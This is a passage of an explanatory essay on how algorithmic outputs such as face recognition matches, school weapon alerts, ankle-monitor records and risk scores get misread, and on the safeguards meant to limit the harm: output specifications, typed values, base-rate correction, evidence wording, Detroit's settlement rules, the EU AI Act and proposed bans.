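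NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter to a similar mismatch in 1999, when the spacecraft reached Mars on a much lower path than planned. A ground program written by Lockheed Martin had calculated the push from small thruster firings in pound-force seconds, but the navigation software treated the figures as newton-seconds. One pound-force second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, so the navigators underestimated the effect of each firing by that factor. The written specification for the file required metric units, but nobody had made sure that the program followed it.

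The surveillance error would be harder to correct and to discover than the orbiter's. Engineers could have corrected the orbiter's figures by multiplying them by 4.45, but no formula can turn uncertainty back into the probability of being the wanted person. NASA knew something had gone wrong when it lost contact with the spacecraft, whereas a camera that follows a woman instead of the wanted man keeps working and logs no error.

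### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

Organisations can lose part of an output's meaning even when each person understands the message they receive. People pass on what the next person seems to need, and they can easily leave out doubts. In the Lipps case, Fargo's detectives received a face search result without learning that the submitted image came from a fake ID.

On 20 October 2025, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, drew their guns on Taki Allen, a 17-year-old who was sitting outside his high school after football practice. They made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him. Software monitoring the school's cameras had mistaken his bag of Doritos for a gun, according to The Conversation's *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions*.

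The school, the police and the software company, Omnilert, have publicly explained how the alert reached the police. Omnilert said its reviewers thought the image showed a gun and forwarded it to the school district's safety staff. The staff decided there was no weapon and cancelled the alert. The principal apparently didn't know about the cancellation. She reported the matter to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct for support. The police said they had responded to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

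The original output was wrong. Omnilert's reviewers missed the error, but the district's staff caught it. The principal then acted on an alert that was no longer valid. By the time the alert reached the precinct, it had become a report of a person with a weapon, which an officer would naturally take to mean that someone had seen a weapon.

The Conversation's commentary argues that AI systems produce probabilities, which people treat as certainties. That doesn't quite fit this case, because the district's staff had questioned and rejected the alert. Their decision did not reach the principal, and a confidence score on the original alert would not have shown it.

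The lost cancellation also undermines a common argument for sensitive detectors. Lowering the alert threshold helps the software catch more guns but also makes it flag more harmless objects. A school might accept the extra false alarms if its staff can discard them within seconds. But discarding an alert only protects people if those who received it are told it was cancelled.

### Two readings of an ankle monitor

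People may also misread outputs about themselves. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Same Data Differently*, interviewed 26 people serving sentences in the community in China and 12 officials who supervised such people. Most of the 26 wore GPS ankle monitors, which record whether the wearer stays within a permitted area.

Wearers know where they were and try to work out what the system recorded, while officials see the record and try to work out what the wearer did. If a record shows someone outside the boundary for two minutes, he may have crossed it, or the GPS position may have drifted while he sat at home.

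Officials said they often made allowances for brief crossings, short delays and lost signals. The wearers rarely saw this, because the system typically showed them records and outcomes without the reasoning in between. Many thought the system was automatic and unforgiving. Some came home much earlier than required or avoided the edges of their permitted area. Meng and colleagues call this gap "interpretive misalignment", and distinguish the accuracy of the record from the accuracy of the judgment someone draws from it. This is close to the distinction between a wrong output and a misread one.

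Some wearers tested the system by standing near the boundary to see how far their recorded position drifted, or by checking in at slightly different times. Meng and colleagues say these tests were mostly attempts to learn the rules. But officials also looked for patterns and could treat repeated small delays as a sign of a person's attitude or risk. Wearers who were only trying to learn the rules could therefore create records that made them look less compliant.

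The interviews can't show how often this happened. They relied on people's memories, and the researchers did not compare the accounts with the monitoring logs.

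## How can an output be made harder to misread?

Developers can start by writing an output specification, which states what the output measures, for which population, and what nobody may infer from it. The one below is for the first module of the embassy surveillance system, which compares each passer-by with a wanted person and passes on its uncertainty. The details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
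|---|---|
| Quantity | Shannon entropy of two probabilities: that the face is the wanted person's, and that it is somebody else's |
| Unit | Bits |
| Valid range | 0 to 1, or "no usable result" |
| Population | Adults whom the embassy's fixed cameras film in daylight |
| Base rate assumed | 30% of faces belong to the wanted person, as in the test images |
| Permitted uses | Choosing which faces to photograph again or show to an examiner |
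| Forbidden inferences | That a high value makes someone likelier to be the wanted person; that a low value identifies or clears anyone; anything about a person's conduct or the grounds for a stop |

The last row matters most, because a user who knows that the number is an entropy may still find a high value suspicious. The base rate also helps users interpret the output. The module gave the woman with a scarf over her face a 0.30 probability of being the wanted person. It would give the same probability to anyone it had no information about, because 30% of the test faces were his.

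A specification fails if people don't read it or programs don't follow it. The Mars Climate Orbiter was lost even though its specification correctly required metric units. It also helps to state what a number means alongside the number itself, because people like Fargo's detectives receive results second-hand.

### Values that software can refuse

A type is a label in a program that describes what sort of value something is, such as a whole number or a piece of text. As *Static Analysis for Probabilistic Programs* (2019) explains, types restrict which programs a compiler will allow. (A compiler translates a programmer's code into a form the computer can run.) Both embassy modules used the general type "number", so the compiler accepted the connection between them. The programmers could have defined narrower types:

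```
first module sends:      IdentityEntropy(0.88 bits)
second module accepts:   WantedProbability
compiler:                error, wrong type
```

The programmers would then have found the mistake before the system watched anyone.

A compiler checks only the code it is given. If the modules are separate programs that exchange messages, each message has to include the value's name and unit, and the receiving program has to reject unexpected names. This protection is lost if someone saves the numbers to a shared file without their names and units.

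Types can't detect a false label either. If the first team labels its entropy `WantedProbability`, every check will pass. Some research languages can catch certain false labels, though. *A Gradual Probabilistic Lambda Calculus* (2026) describes one whose types can include probabilities. In its example, a function is declared to return an answer, rather than an error, at least 95% of the time. It can take either of two routes, which succeed 90% and 98% of the time. If it takes the worse route with probability *w*, its success rate is 0.98 − 0.08*w*, so the declaration is true only if *w* is at most 0.375. A check like this finds declarations that contradict the code, but it can't establish whether "true" means that the system has found the wanted man or only that it has identified somebody.

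### Three questions, three fields

A record can also keep apart the questions that officers tend to run together.

| Field | Who or what may fill it | Entry without evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who is this? | A face search, then an examiner | "Possible match, unconfirmed" |
| What did this person do? | An investigator, using evidence from outside the face search | "Not assessed" |
| What does the law allow? | A supervisor, lawyer or judge | "Not assessed" |

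In the case of Nick, the Florida father, the first field would have held a correct name and the second would have held "not assessed" until a detective found evidence of who was using the dating account. "Not assessed" is better than a blank, which a reader could take to mean that the person did nothing or that somebody had checked. Fargo's detectives would have learned that the submitted image came from a fake ID if another field had recorded its source.

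Chudasama, Palmieri and colleagues (2026) give an example from computer security in *When "Benign" Is Unverified*. They studied a public collection of memory images, which are copies of a computer's working memory at one moment. The collection pairs images of infected machines with images of supposedly clean ones. A set of fixed rules for detecting signs of malicious software flagged every clean image. The clean images averaged slightly more signs of injected code than the infected ones, 11.73 against 10.93.

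When the rules contradict a machine's "clean" label, the machine may still be uninfected, because legitimate security products also inject code, and copying the memory of a running computer can create inconsistencies that look suspicious. Chudasama and colleagues therefore record the contradiction, the reason for it, and whether the memory image is fit for training. Their record has no field for "compromised", because "no rule-layer output can establish it". They propose adding a `verified_state` field, which only a separate verification step could fill, with the values clean, compromised, disputed and unverified.

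They haven't yet filled that field for any image, so this safeguard is still an untested design. In police work, software can stop a face search from writing to the conduct field, but it can't stop a detective from typing in the same result in his own words. The warrant application for Robert Dillon similarly presented a resemblance as an identification.

### Correcting for the local base rate

The embassy module assumed that 30% of faces belonged to the wanted man. If 10,000 people pass the embassy in a day and he is one of them, the true figure is one in 10,000. Someone who knows both base rates can correct the probability. In clear view, the wanted man scored 0.97:

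old odds = 0.97 / 0.03 ≈ 32.3

likelihood ratio = 32.3 / (0.30 / 0.70) ≈ 75

new odds = 75 × (1 / 9,999) ≈ 0.0075

The corrected probability is about 0.75%, even though he really is the wanted man. The correction is still right, because a likelihood ratio of 75 is too weak to pick one person out of 10,000. Of all the faces that score as he did, fewer than one in 100 would be his.

The malware study shows the same effect with real data. When the classifier gave a verdict, it flagged 11 of 25 infected images and 5 of 16 supposedly clean ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.41. About 61% of these images were infected, and 69% of the flags were right. Chudasama and colleagues calculate that if 1% of computers were infected, only 1.4% of flags would be right. At that base rate, a flag would be more likely right than wrong only if the likelihood ratio exceeded 99.

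The main difficulty is that the local base rate is often unknown. The man's probability would be 7% if the rate outside the embassy were one in 1,000, but 0.08% if it were one in 100,000. An accurate display would show that range. Estimating the base rate from the system's own alerts would be circular. Knowles, Richards and colleagues warn in *Humble Machines* (2022) that developers who expect many benefit claimants to be dishonest will see a high number of rejections as proof that the system works.

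Recalibration also needs enough cases. Chudasama and colleagues had only eight images for adjusting their classifier's probabilities. Even on those eight images, the adjusted probabilities had a Brier score of 0.496, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

### Words, numbers or no score?

Many forensic scientists give courts a standard phrase in place of a likelihood ratio. In one scale reproduced in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025), "strong support" means a ratio between 1,000 and 10,000, but the same phrase covers different ranges in other scales. According to *Forensic Science and How Statistics Can Help It* (2023), experts proposed more conservative scales after DNA typing made very large ratios common.

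An output's wording can also greatly overstate the evidence. Aggadi, Moreton and Busey (2026), in *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, reanalysed tests in which professional examiners compared photographs of faces. In one test, 57 examiners each rated 20 pairs. They gave the top rating, "strong support" for the same person, in 158 of 684 judgments of matching pairs and 4 of 456 of non-matching pairs. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 26. Under the researchers' model, which uses the whole spread of ratings, no pair in this test has a ratio above 27. On a European scale they cite, "strong support" starts at a ratio of 10,000.

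These ratios pool results from good and bad examiners, and some of the tests deliberately used difficult images, so a skilled examiner with two clear photographs may well provide stronger evidence. But that evidence would have to be hundreds of times stronger to justify the phrase. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* raises the same concern about firearms examiners' wording.

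A ratio of 26 can still be useful if the reader knows what to do with it. *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* recommends giving the number before any phrase, and suggests a table showing how it changes different starting points. For a ratio of 26, the table might look like this:

| Chance of a match before the comparison | Chance after |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.5% |
| 1 in 20 | 58% |
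| 1 in 2 | 96% |

Readers can misjudge the strength of evidence whether it is given in words or numbers. Ribeiro, McKimmie and Tangen (2022), in *Diagnostic information produces better calibrated judgments about forensic comparison evidence*, cite experiments in which a phrase for weak incriminating evidence made people more inclined to think the defendant innocent, while a number correctly shifted them toward guilt. But *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (2023) describes a study in which jurors responded much the same to fingerprint evidence whether its likelihood ratio was 10 or 100,000.

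Ribeiro and colleagues told some of their 738 participants how often fingerprint examiners had been right in tests, and gave the others a likelihood ratio. People's judgments varied more with the strength of the evidence when they saw the accuracy figures. However, even perfect reasoners would have seemed more sensitive to the accuracy figures, because the two groups saw different ranges of evidence. The accuracy figures ran from 50%, which is no better than chance, to 99%, equivalent to likelihood ratios from 1 to 99, while the other group saw ratios from 5 to at least 550,000. Someone who started with a 10% belief that the print was the defendant's should have ended between 10% and 92% in the first group, and between 36% and almost 100% in the second. In a second experiment, with 499 people, those who saw both kinds of information tended to disregard the likelihood ratio.

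The best format may depend on the task. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025) asked 329 students to work out the chance that someone who tested positive for a virus was infected. Each student saw the information both as natural frequencies, which are counts such as "8 out of 10 infected people test positive", and as odds with a likelihood ratio.

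| | Correct with natural frequencies | Correct with odds and a likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One positive test | 36.2% | 21.6% |
| Two positive tests | 4.9% | 10.6% |

Odds are the better format in the second row because the arithmetic is shorter. The odds of infection start at 10 to 990, one positive test multiplies them by 8 to give 80 to 990, and another gives 640 to 990. A detective who combines a face search with phone records has the same kind of task. But nearly nine in ten students got the answer wrong even in the better format, so a program should do the multiplication.

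Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers and concluded that the papers don't show which format is best. None of them tested phrases that keep the form of a likelihood ratio, such as "much more probable if the two images show the same person". Format may also matter less in practice than in experiments. *Current state*, a review of DNA evidence, reports that Bali and Martire found no significant difference between formats when people read an entire expert report.

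Another option is to hide the score. In Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, random scores changed how closely people thought the candidates resembled the robber, and hiding the scores would remove that influence. But an officer who sees only a name can't tell a close resemblance from a poor one, and may mistake the name for a definite identification.

### When should a system return no result?

A system can also use selective abstention, which means withholding any prediction whose confidence falls below a threshold and leaving a person to decide without it. This can prevent some errors, but it doesn't help everyone equally.

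In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested abstention, which withholds a classifier's least confident predictions, on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. Average accuracy rose on all five. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, withholding half the predictions raised accuracy from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group of examples, but only from 65% to 75% for the worst. On a task of identifying hair colour in photographs of faces, the worst group's accuracy fell. The classifier had learned to use gender as a clue to hair colour, so it was often confidently wrong about people who didn't fit the pattern, and abstention didn't remove those mistakes. Training the classifier to be equally accurate for every group largely solved the problem, but this requires developers to know which group each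 training example belongs to.

Sargeant and colleagues object to abstention even where it improves accuracy. Predictions for under-represented groups are often more uncertain, so members of these groups would more often be sent to an unaided official, whose decision may be slower and less consistent. The researchers argue that this could be unlawful discrimination under Britain's Equality Act 2010. They prefer to show every prediction and put a warning beside the uncertain ones, though they accept that nobody yet knows whether this leads to better decisions.

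Their objection fits loans better than surveillance. A loan applicant loses time when the system abstains, while a passer-by may walk on. But if officers respond to "no usable result" by asking for identification, the people whom the cameras read badly would face the most checks. An officer might also repeat the original misreading by assuming that someone the system can't read is hiding something. Giving the reason, such as "image too dark", should make that mistake less likely.

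Abstention can also make a system useless. One version of the malware system referred 42 of 43 images to an analyst, mainly because nearly every score fell in the middle band. When Chudasama and colleagues switched off all the uncertainty checks, the system still referred 41. They argue that developers should publish the referral rate as a drawback, since every referral takes up an examiner's time.

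### Testing what users think an output means

Before deploying a system, developers can show its future users a realistic output and ask what it means. At the embassy, they might show an officer the woman's 0.88 and offer four answers:

- the chance that she is the wanted person
- the chance that she is planning an attack
- how closely her face resembles the wanted person's
- how unsure the system is whether she is the wanted person

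The misreading rate is the share of users who choose one of the first three answers, and the answer they choose shows which misunderstanding the display should prevent. Chicago's police could have learned a lot by asking district commanders what share of the people with a risk score were gang members. One commander later guessed that nearly all of them were members or associates, far above the department's own figure for confirmed members.

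Schulz and colleagues similarly analysed students' wrong answers. When the problem used natural frequencies and one positive test, the most common mistake was to give the share of infected people who test positive instead of the share of people testing positive who are infected. This reverses the probability, as the prosecutor's fallacy does.

Asking users whether an output seems clear is a poor substitute for testing whether they understand it. In *Decision-Making about Healthcare Related Tests and Diagnostic Strategies*, people who tried out tables of medical evidence described likelihood ratios as difficult to understand. The students in Schulz's study also found likelihood ratios harder than natural frequencies, but they did better with likelihood ratios when there were two positive tests.

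The test needs enough people, because even if none of 30 officers misreads the output, the true misreading rate could still be as high as about 10%. It should also include people who receive the output second-hand, and show it to them as they would normally get it, such as in a dispatcher's message. Passing the test doesn't guarantee good decisions, because an officer who knows exactly what a score measures may still trust it too much or forget the definition under pressure.

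Programs need a comprehension test as well. The two embassy teams tested only their own modules. They could have tested the modules together on a case where the two readings of the number lead to different results, such as the wanted man in clear view.

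## Which rules on using outputs reduce the harm?

A rule about how people use an output can limit harm even when nobody can make the output clearer. For example, when developers can't remove a bias, *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* suggests compensating for it with a rule never to act on an output alone.

Danks and London's example is an algorithm that relies on information it shouldn't use. Compensating for the problem works less well when people misread an output, because they don't know they need to compensate. An officer who mistakes a similarity score for a probability sees no reason to discount it. A fixed rule requiring other evidence protects people whether or not the officer understands the score, and also when the output is wrong. But the other evidence has to be independent of the output, or it may repeat the same error.

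UNIDIR divides responsibility for reducing bias in autonomous weapons among four groups. The last column of the table applies this division to police face searches.

| Group | What UNIDIR says the group can do | Equivalent for a face search |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Change the algorithms or the way they build them | Stop showing similarity as a percentage |
| Buyers | Set standards, or demand details of training data and intended uses | Require an output specification in the contract |
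| Regulators and testers | Ban or restrict a system, or test it before deployment | Forbid arrests based on a match alone |
| Operators | Decide whether, when and where to use the system | Refuse to search with a blurred image |

A drawback of sharing responsibility is that each group may assume another has checked. Action News Jax reported that in Jalil Richardson's case, the sheriff's office obtained a warrant, a judge found probable cause, and the State Attorney's Office also considered the evidence sufficient. As far as the public record shows, all three relied mainly on one face search and the line-ups that followed it.

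### What Detroit agreed to

The most detailed American rule on independent evidence comes from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after a facial recognition search. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) ended his lawsuit and contains the settlement. The city admitted no liability but accepted rules that the court can enforce until June 2028.

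Detroit's rules bar police from arresting someone, or asking for a warrant, solely because a face search produced a lead and a witness then picked that person from a line-up. Police also need independent and reliable evidence, such as phone location data or DNA. Prosecutors in Jacksonville relied on just a face search lead and a line-up identification.

Detroit also restricts the line-up itself. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) argues that a line-up based only on a face search is "rigged", because a computer has already chosen someone who looks like the culprit. The settlement addresses this in several ways:

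- A supervisor must confirm beforehand that other reliable evidence links the suspect to the crime.
- The line-up may not include the photograph that the search returned.
- The witness must have seen the culprit in person. The person who picked out Williams had only watched a video.
- Fillers must fit the witness's description of the culprit.
- An officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect must show the photographs one at a time, so that the witness can't simply pick the closest of six.

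Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each lead. Their report must include the submitted image, both as the police received it and after any editing, and note anything that makes it less reliable, such as poor light.

The report must also state how many other photographs of the same person are in the database, because this can reveal evidence against a match. If the database holds six photographs of a man and the program returned only one, the resemblance may be peculiar to that photograph.

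Police must attach the report to any warrant request, so the judge should see the warnings too. Two senior officers must approve the arrest or warrant request, and the penalty for breaking the policy is dismissal.

The directive may go too far in requiring police to establish probable cause by methods "other than Facial Recognition". In the search of ten million records, a match and independent phone records together gave a 98% chance that the candidate was the culprit. Without the match, the same phone records would raise that chance from one in 20 million to only about one in 20,000. Police who followed the rule literally would therefore ignore useful evidence. But detectives rarely start with ten million equally likely suspects, and the rule is easier to follow than a calculation.

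Eurasia Review suggests a similar test for other places: removing the algorithm's suggestion from the case file and asking what reliable evidence still connects the person to the offence. The test also has to exclude the line-up, since the suspect was in it only because of the search.

### Do police follow "lead only" policies?

Many police forces say that a face search provides only an investigative lead. In 2025, The Washington Post found that 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. In most of these cases, this broke the department's own policy.

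The count depends heavily on which departments kept usable records. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* reports that the Post identified 75 departments using the technology. Of these, 40 shared records, and 23 of those had records detailed enough to judge. Fifteen of the 23 (65%) had made at least one arrest that broke the rules. If every other department had followed the rules, the share would be 20% of all 75. Neither figure measures the share of arrests that broke the rules, because a department with one such arrest counts the same as one with dozens.

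The Post's summary of its investigation, in the Online Journalism Awards' *Arrested by AI*, says that police treat matches as evidence of guilt despite "zero scientific testing" of the tools' reliability. The claim about testing is too strong, because NIST tests face recognition algorithms, though its tests don't measure how reliably a detective using one finds the culprit. The investigation is better evidence of rule-breaking than of misreading, since an officer may know that a match is only a lead and still not look further.

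A department can also comply with a weak policy without gathering any independent evidence. In Richardson's case, Reason notes that the only investigative step identified besides the face search was the photo line-up, which depended on that search.

Internal checks are hard to verify as well. New York's police require a second examiner and a supervisor to review candidates before investigators receive them. Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches* cites a city watchdog's finding that about 33% of the Intelligence Division's searches in 2024 and 2025 were marked as having no supervisory review. The written requirements were ambiguous, so some of these may not have been violations. Units also failed to document second examiners' reviews, so it is difficult to tell whether they took place.

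### What has happened in Detroit since?

Detroit police now use face recognition far less. The table combines figures from BridgeDetroit, a local news site, and Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*.

| Year | Searches |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 |
| 2021 | 136 |
| 2023 | 100 |
| 2024 | 28 |
| 2025 | 9 |

The department credits the policy changes that followed the settlement, but some of the new rules came earlier. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that the police chief, James White, had banned the use of face-search photographs in line-ups and would require two captains to review arrest warrants. He announced this in August 2023, two days after the ACLU of Michigan publicised another wrongful arrest lawsuit, brought by Porcha Woodruff. The Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition* (2023) policy, which it approved that month,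 required two written approvals before an arrest. The counts can't separate the effect of the settlement from the effects of these rules or the bad publicity.

Searches also produce fewer leads. About 60% of searches in 2020 returned a possible match, but only one of the nine in 2025 produced a lead. If the rate were still 60%, a result that low would occur about 0.4% of the time. Examiners may have become stricter, or detectives may now save searches for harder cases.

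Fewer searches should mean fewer wrongful arrests, but it's too early to tell whether each search has become safer. The three earlier years in the table had about 350 searches, one of which led to a known wrongful arrest, Woodruff's. At that rate, the 37 searches in 2024 and 2025 would have led to about 0.1 wrongful arrests. No wrongful arrest is known from those two years, but we would expect that even if the rules had not made individual searches any safer.

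The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) recorded no searches that violated policy that year, up to 28 December. The figure is self-reported and covers searches, not the arrests that may follow them. The department told BridgeDetroit that it had no statistics on how many searches had led to arrests.

The settlement also required an audit of arrests and warrants that followed face searches between February 2017 and August 2023. Auditors had to record whether independent evidence supported each one, and notify prosecutors if none did. The department says it has completed the audit, but it did not immediately give BridgeDetroit a summary of the findings.

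### Do written warnings change decisions?

A warning is a cheaper safeguard because it doesn't require anyone to find more evidence. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court required reports containing COMPAS scores to caution judges about five things:

- The developer treats its method as a trade secret, so the court can't see how COMPAS weighs different factors.
- The scores come from group data and identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals.
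- Nobody had tested the tool on a Wisconsin population.
- Some studies had asked whether it disproportionately rates minority defendants as high risk.
- The developers designed it for decisions by prison and probation authorities, not for sentencing.

These cautions give a judge reasons to doubt the score, but they don't include the facts that it predicts arrest instead of crime and that decile 8 doesn't mean an 80% chance of arrest. A 2017 comment in the Harvard Law Review objected that the cautions don't show how serious each problem is. A judge who accepts all five still doesn't know whether to discount a high score slightly or ignore it.

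There is little direct evidence on whether the cautions have changed sentences. The court's other requirement may matter more. A judge who considers a score must explain which other factors independently support the sentence, and may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Like Detroit's rule, this limits how the score may be used, even by someone who misunderstands it. But the score can influence a judge before she writes her explanation.

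Warnings have failed in some police cases. The lead report in Williams's case stated that it was not a positive identification or probable cause for arrest. In a letter about Maryland's rules, the ACLU of Maryland argues that such warnings have long been standard and don't prevent wrongful arrests without a clearer definition of independent evidence. Warnings may have worked in other cases, but those are hard to count because no wrongful arrest occurs when a detective heeds a warning and drops a weak lead. Still, an explanation of likelihood ratios did not reduce the prosecutor's fallacy in Thompson and colleagues' experiment, which gives little reason to expect much from a printed warning.

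Detroit now warns investigators that any result will be false if the culprit has no photograph in the database, which is more specific than most warnings. This corrects the assumption that the top candidate must be the culprit, but investigators still don't know whether the culprit is in the database.

### What does European law require?

The European Union's AI Act comes closer than the American rules to regulating misreading directly. It classifies many systems used by police, courts and immigration authorities as high-risk. Article 13 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that users can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system can interpret its output correctly, are aware of automation bias, and can disregard the output.

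These articles would apply to most of the mistakes in the surveillance example. A developer who labelled identity uncertainty "surveillance value" would struggle to show that users could interpret it. But the Act doesn't set a maximum misreading rate or require a comprehension test, so a developer might try to comply with a long manual that few officers read.

Article 14 also bars anyone from acting on a remote biometric identification, such as a face match from surveillance footage, until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Suppose one examiner wrongly accepts a lookalike 30% of the time. Two examiners would both accept him only 9% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but the rate could stay close to 30% if the same features fooled both.

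EU or national law can exempt police, border, immigration and asylum authorities from the check on the grounds that it is disproportionate, so the authorities with the most power to detain people may not have to carry it out. The check also verifies only identity. Two examiners could correctly confirm that Nick, the Florida father, was the man in the dating account's photographs, even though he was innocent.

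As Eurasia Review notes, Article 5 restricts live face recognition by police in public places and forbids decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on its output. Article 26 likewise forbids such decisions based solely on searches of recorded images. Neither article specifies what else is needed, so a police force might argue that a line-up is enough.

Article 5 also bans systems that predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. It allows systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. The ban's reach again depends on the word "solely", because a police force could add an officer's review or a few other facts and claim that the ban no longer applied.

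The bans have applied since February 2025, but the duties to help users interpret outputs and to verify identifications have not yet taken effect. These duties are part of the Act's rules for high-risk systems and were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed those rules, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules for uses such as biometrics and policing now start on 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't cover a system like Lavender.

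### When a score becomes a decision

A company that produces scores can say that its customers make the decisions. The EU Court of Justice limited this defence in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained the method in general terms but treated the details as a trade secret.

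The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, generally gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only supplied a score and the lender decided. The EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to agree to, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score nearly always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. If SCHUFA's argument had succeeded, applicants might have been unable to find out how the score worked, because the lender might not know and SCHUFA would not have had to explain it.

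The ruling makes the downstream user's behaviour legally important to the developer. A credit bureau now has a reason to find out what lenders do with its scores, which is also how it would discover any misreading. But heavy reliance and misreading are different problems. The ruling would more readily apply to a bank that understands a score perfectly and always follows it than to one that misreads the score but gives it little weight.

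It also doesn't directly bind police, whose criminal investigations fall under a separate EU directive. That directive similarly restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so lawyers could make the same argument about a risk score that officers nearly always follow.

### Rules in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on police face recognition, so the rules vary between agencies and states. For immigration, the Department of Homeland Security's Directive 026-11, adopted in 2023, forbids using face recognition as the sole basis for law enforcement or civil enforcement actions. The rule contradicts ICE's reported view that a match on Mobile Fortify is a definitive determination of someone's immigration status.

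It isn't clear whether the directive still applies. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, and other organisations wrote to ask the department to confirm that it does or provide the current policy. They point out that Customs and Border Protection, which developed the app, checks identity documents when there is a problem with a match. Yet another agency in the same department reportedly trusts a match over contrary evidence.

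The letter also describes a gap in the department's privacy review. Officials decided that existing assessments covered Mobile Fortify, but one concerned people ICE was already investigating or seeking to remove. Agents use the app on people they happen to meet. This changes the privacy risk and also lowers the base rate, because people met by chance are much less likely to be deportable than ICE's existing targets.

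BridgeDetroit reports that at least 15 states restrict or regulate police face recognition. Maryland requires "additional, independently obtained evidence" before police may rely on a face recognition search to establish probable cause. The ACLU of Maryland wants the state police to specify, as Detroit does, that a later line-up doesn't count as such evidence. Montana generally requires a warrant for a face recognition search, which makes police justify running it but doesn't ensure that they interpret the result correctly.

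Disclosure rules let people outside the police catch a misreading. The Washington Post obtained records of more than 1,000 investigations that used facial recognition and found that many of the people arrested never learned of its use (*Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests*, 2024). Someone who doesn't know about a search can't point out that it used a poor photograph or that the line-up depended on it. A New Jersey appeals court ruled in *State v. Arteaga* (2023) that prosecutors had to give a defendant details of the search that led to him, including the system's error rates. Detroit's police must give their reports to prosecutors, who may then have to share them with the defence. Disclosure comes too late to prevent an arrest, but it could shorten the time an innocent person spends in jail.

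### Should some uses be banned?

Police argue that face searches help them find dangerous people. The Michigan State Police says a ban would force examiners to compare images by hand, which would slow investigations and put the public at greater risk. In Britain, the Home Office links live face recognition to 962 arrests by London's Metropolitan Police in the year to September 2025, according to Eurasia Review. The arrest count does not show how many of these people the police would have caught without the technology, or how many were guilty.

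Another argument for their position is that a ban would not end wrongful arrests, since witnesses and detectives misidentified people long before computers did. Without a search, detectives might also rely more on a witness's memory. McConvey attributes the Jacksonville arrests to police treating candidates as probable cause instead of as leads to investigate. If that is the problem, Detroit's rules address it while still letting police use the leads.

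Supporters of a ban reply that police have had such rules for years and often ignored them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, cites the Post's findings as one more reason for a ban, and opposes police use of face recognition even if it is fully accurate. A more accurate algorithm could answer the common objection that the technology misidentifies Black people more often, but it wouldn't answer the EFF's. In News From The States' *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police ban it now*, a speaker at a public meeting says that "guardrails do not fix the core problem", because surveillance systems tend to expand to new targets. That objection is about police power, and would remain even if officers interpreted every score correctly.

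Milwaukee's police department banned all use of face recognition by its officers in February 2026, the day after a tense meeting with its civilian oversight commission. *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee* (Morales and Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the department had been using the technology without any internal procedures. The department still called the technology useful for finding violent criminals but said that public trust was "far more valuable".

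Agencies can evade a ban, just as they can evade rules. In New York, a police investigator had a fire department official run a Clearview search that a judge later found contrary to police policy. Detroit's police no longer pay for face recognition but can ask the state police to run searches. A ban needs to cover searches requested from other agencies, and someone has to check the records.

The Post's findings are strong evidence against trusting officers to follow a "lead only" policy without outside checks. They are weaker evidence against rules like Detroit's, which define what counts as independent evidence and can be enforced by a court. But Detroit hasn't yet shown that such rules work when searches are frequent, since its officers now run less than one a month.

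The case for a ban also depends on what a user can validly infer from an output. A face search can produce a useful lead, so banning it does some harm if police would have investigated the lead properly. But even a perfect face match establishes only who someone is, not their immigration status. A ban on treating the match as proof of status would still let an agent use it to find a record and then check whether the record was correct.
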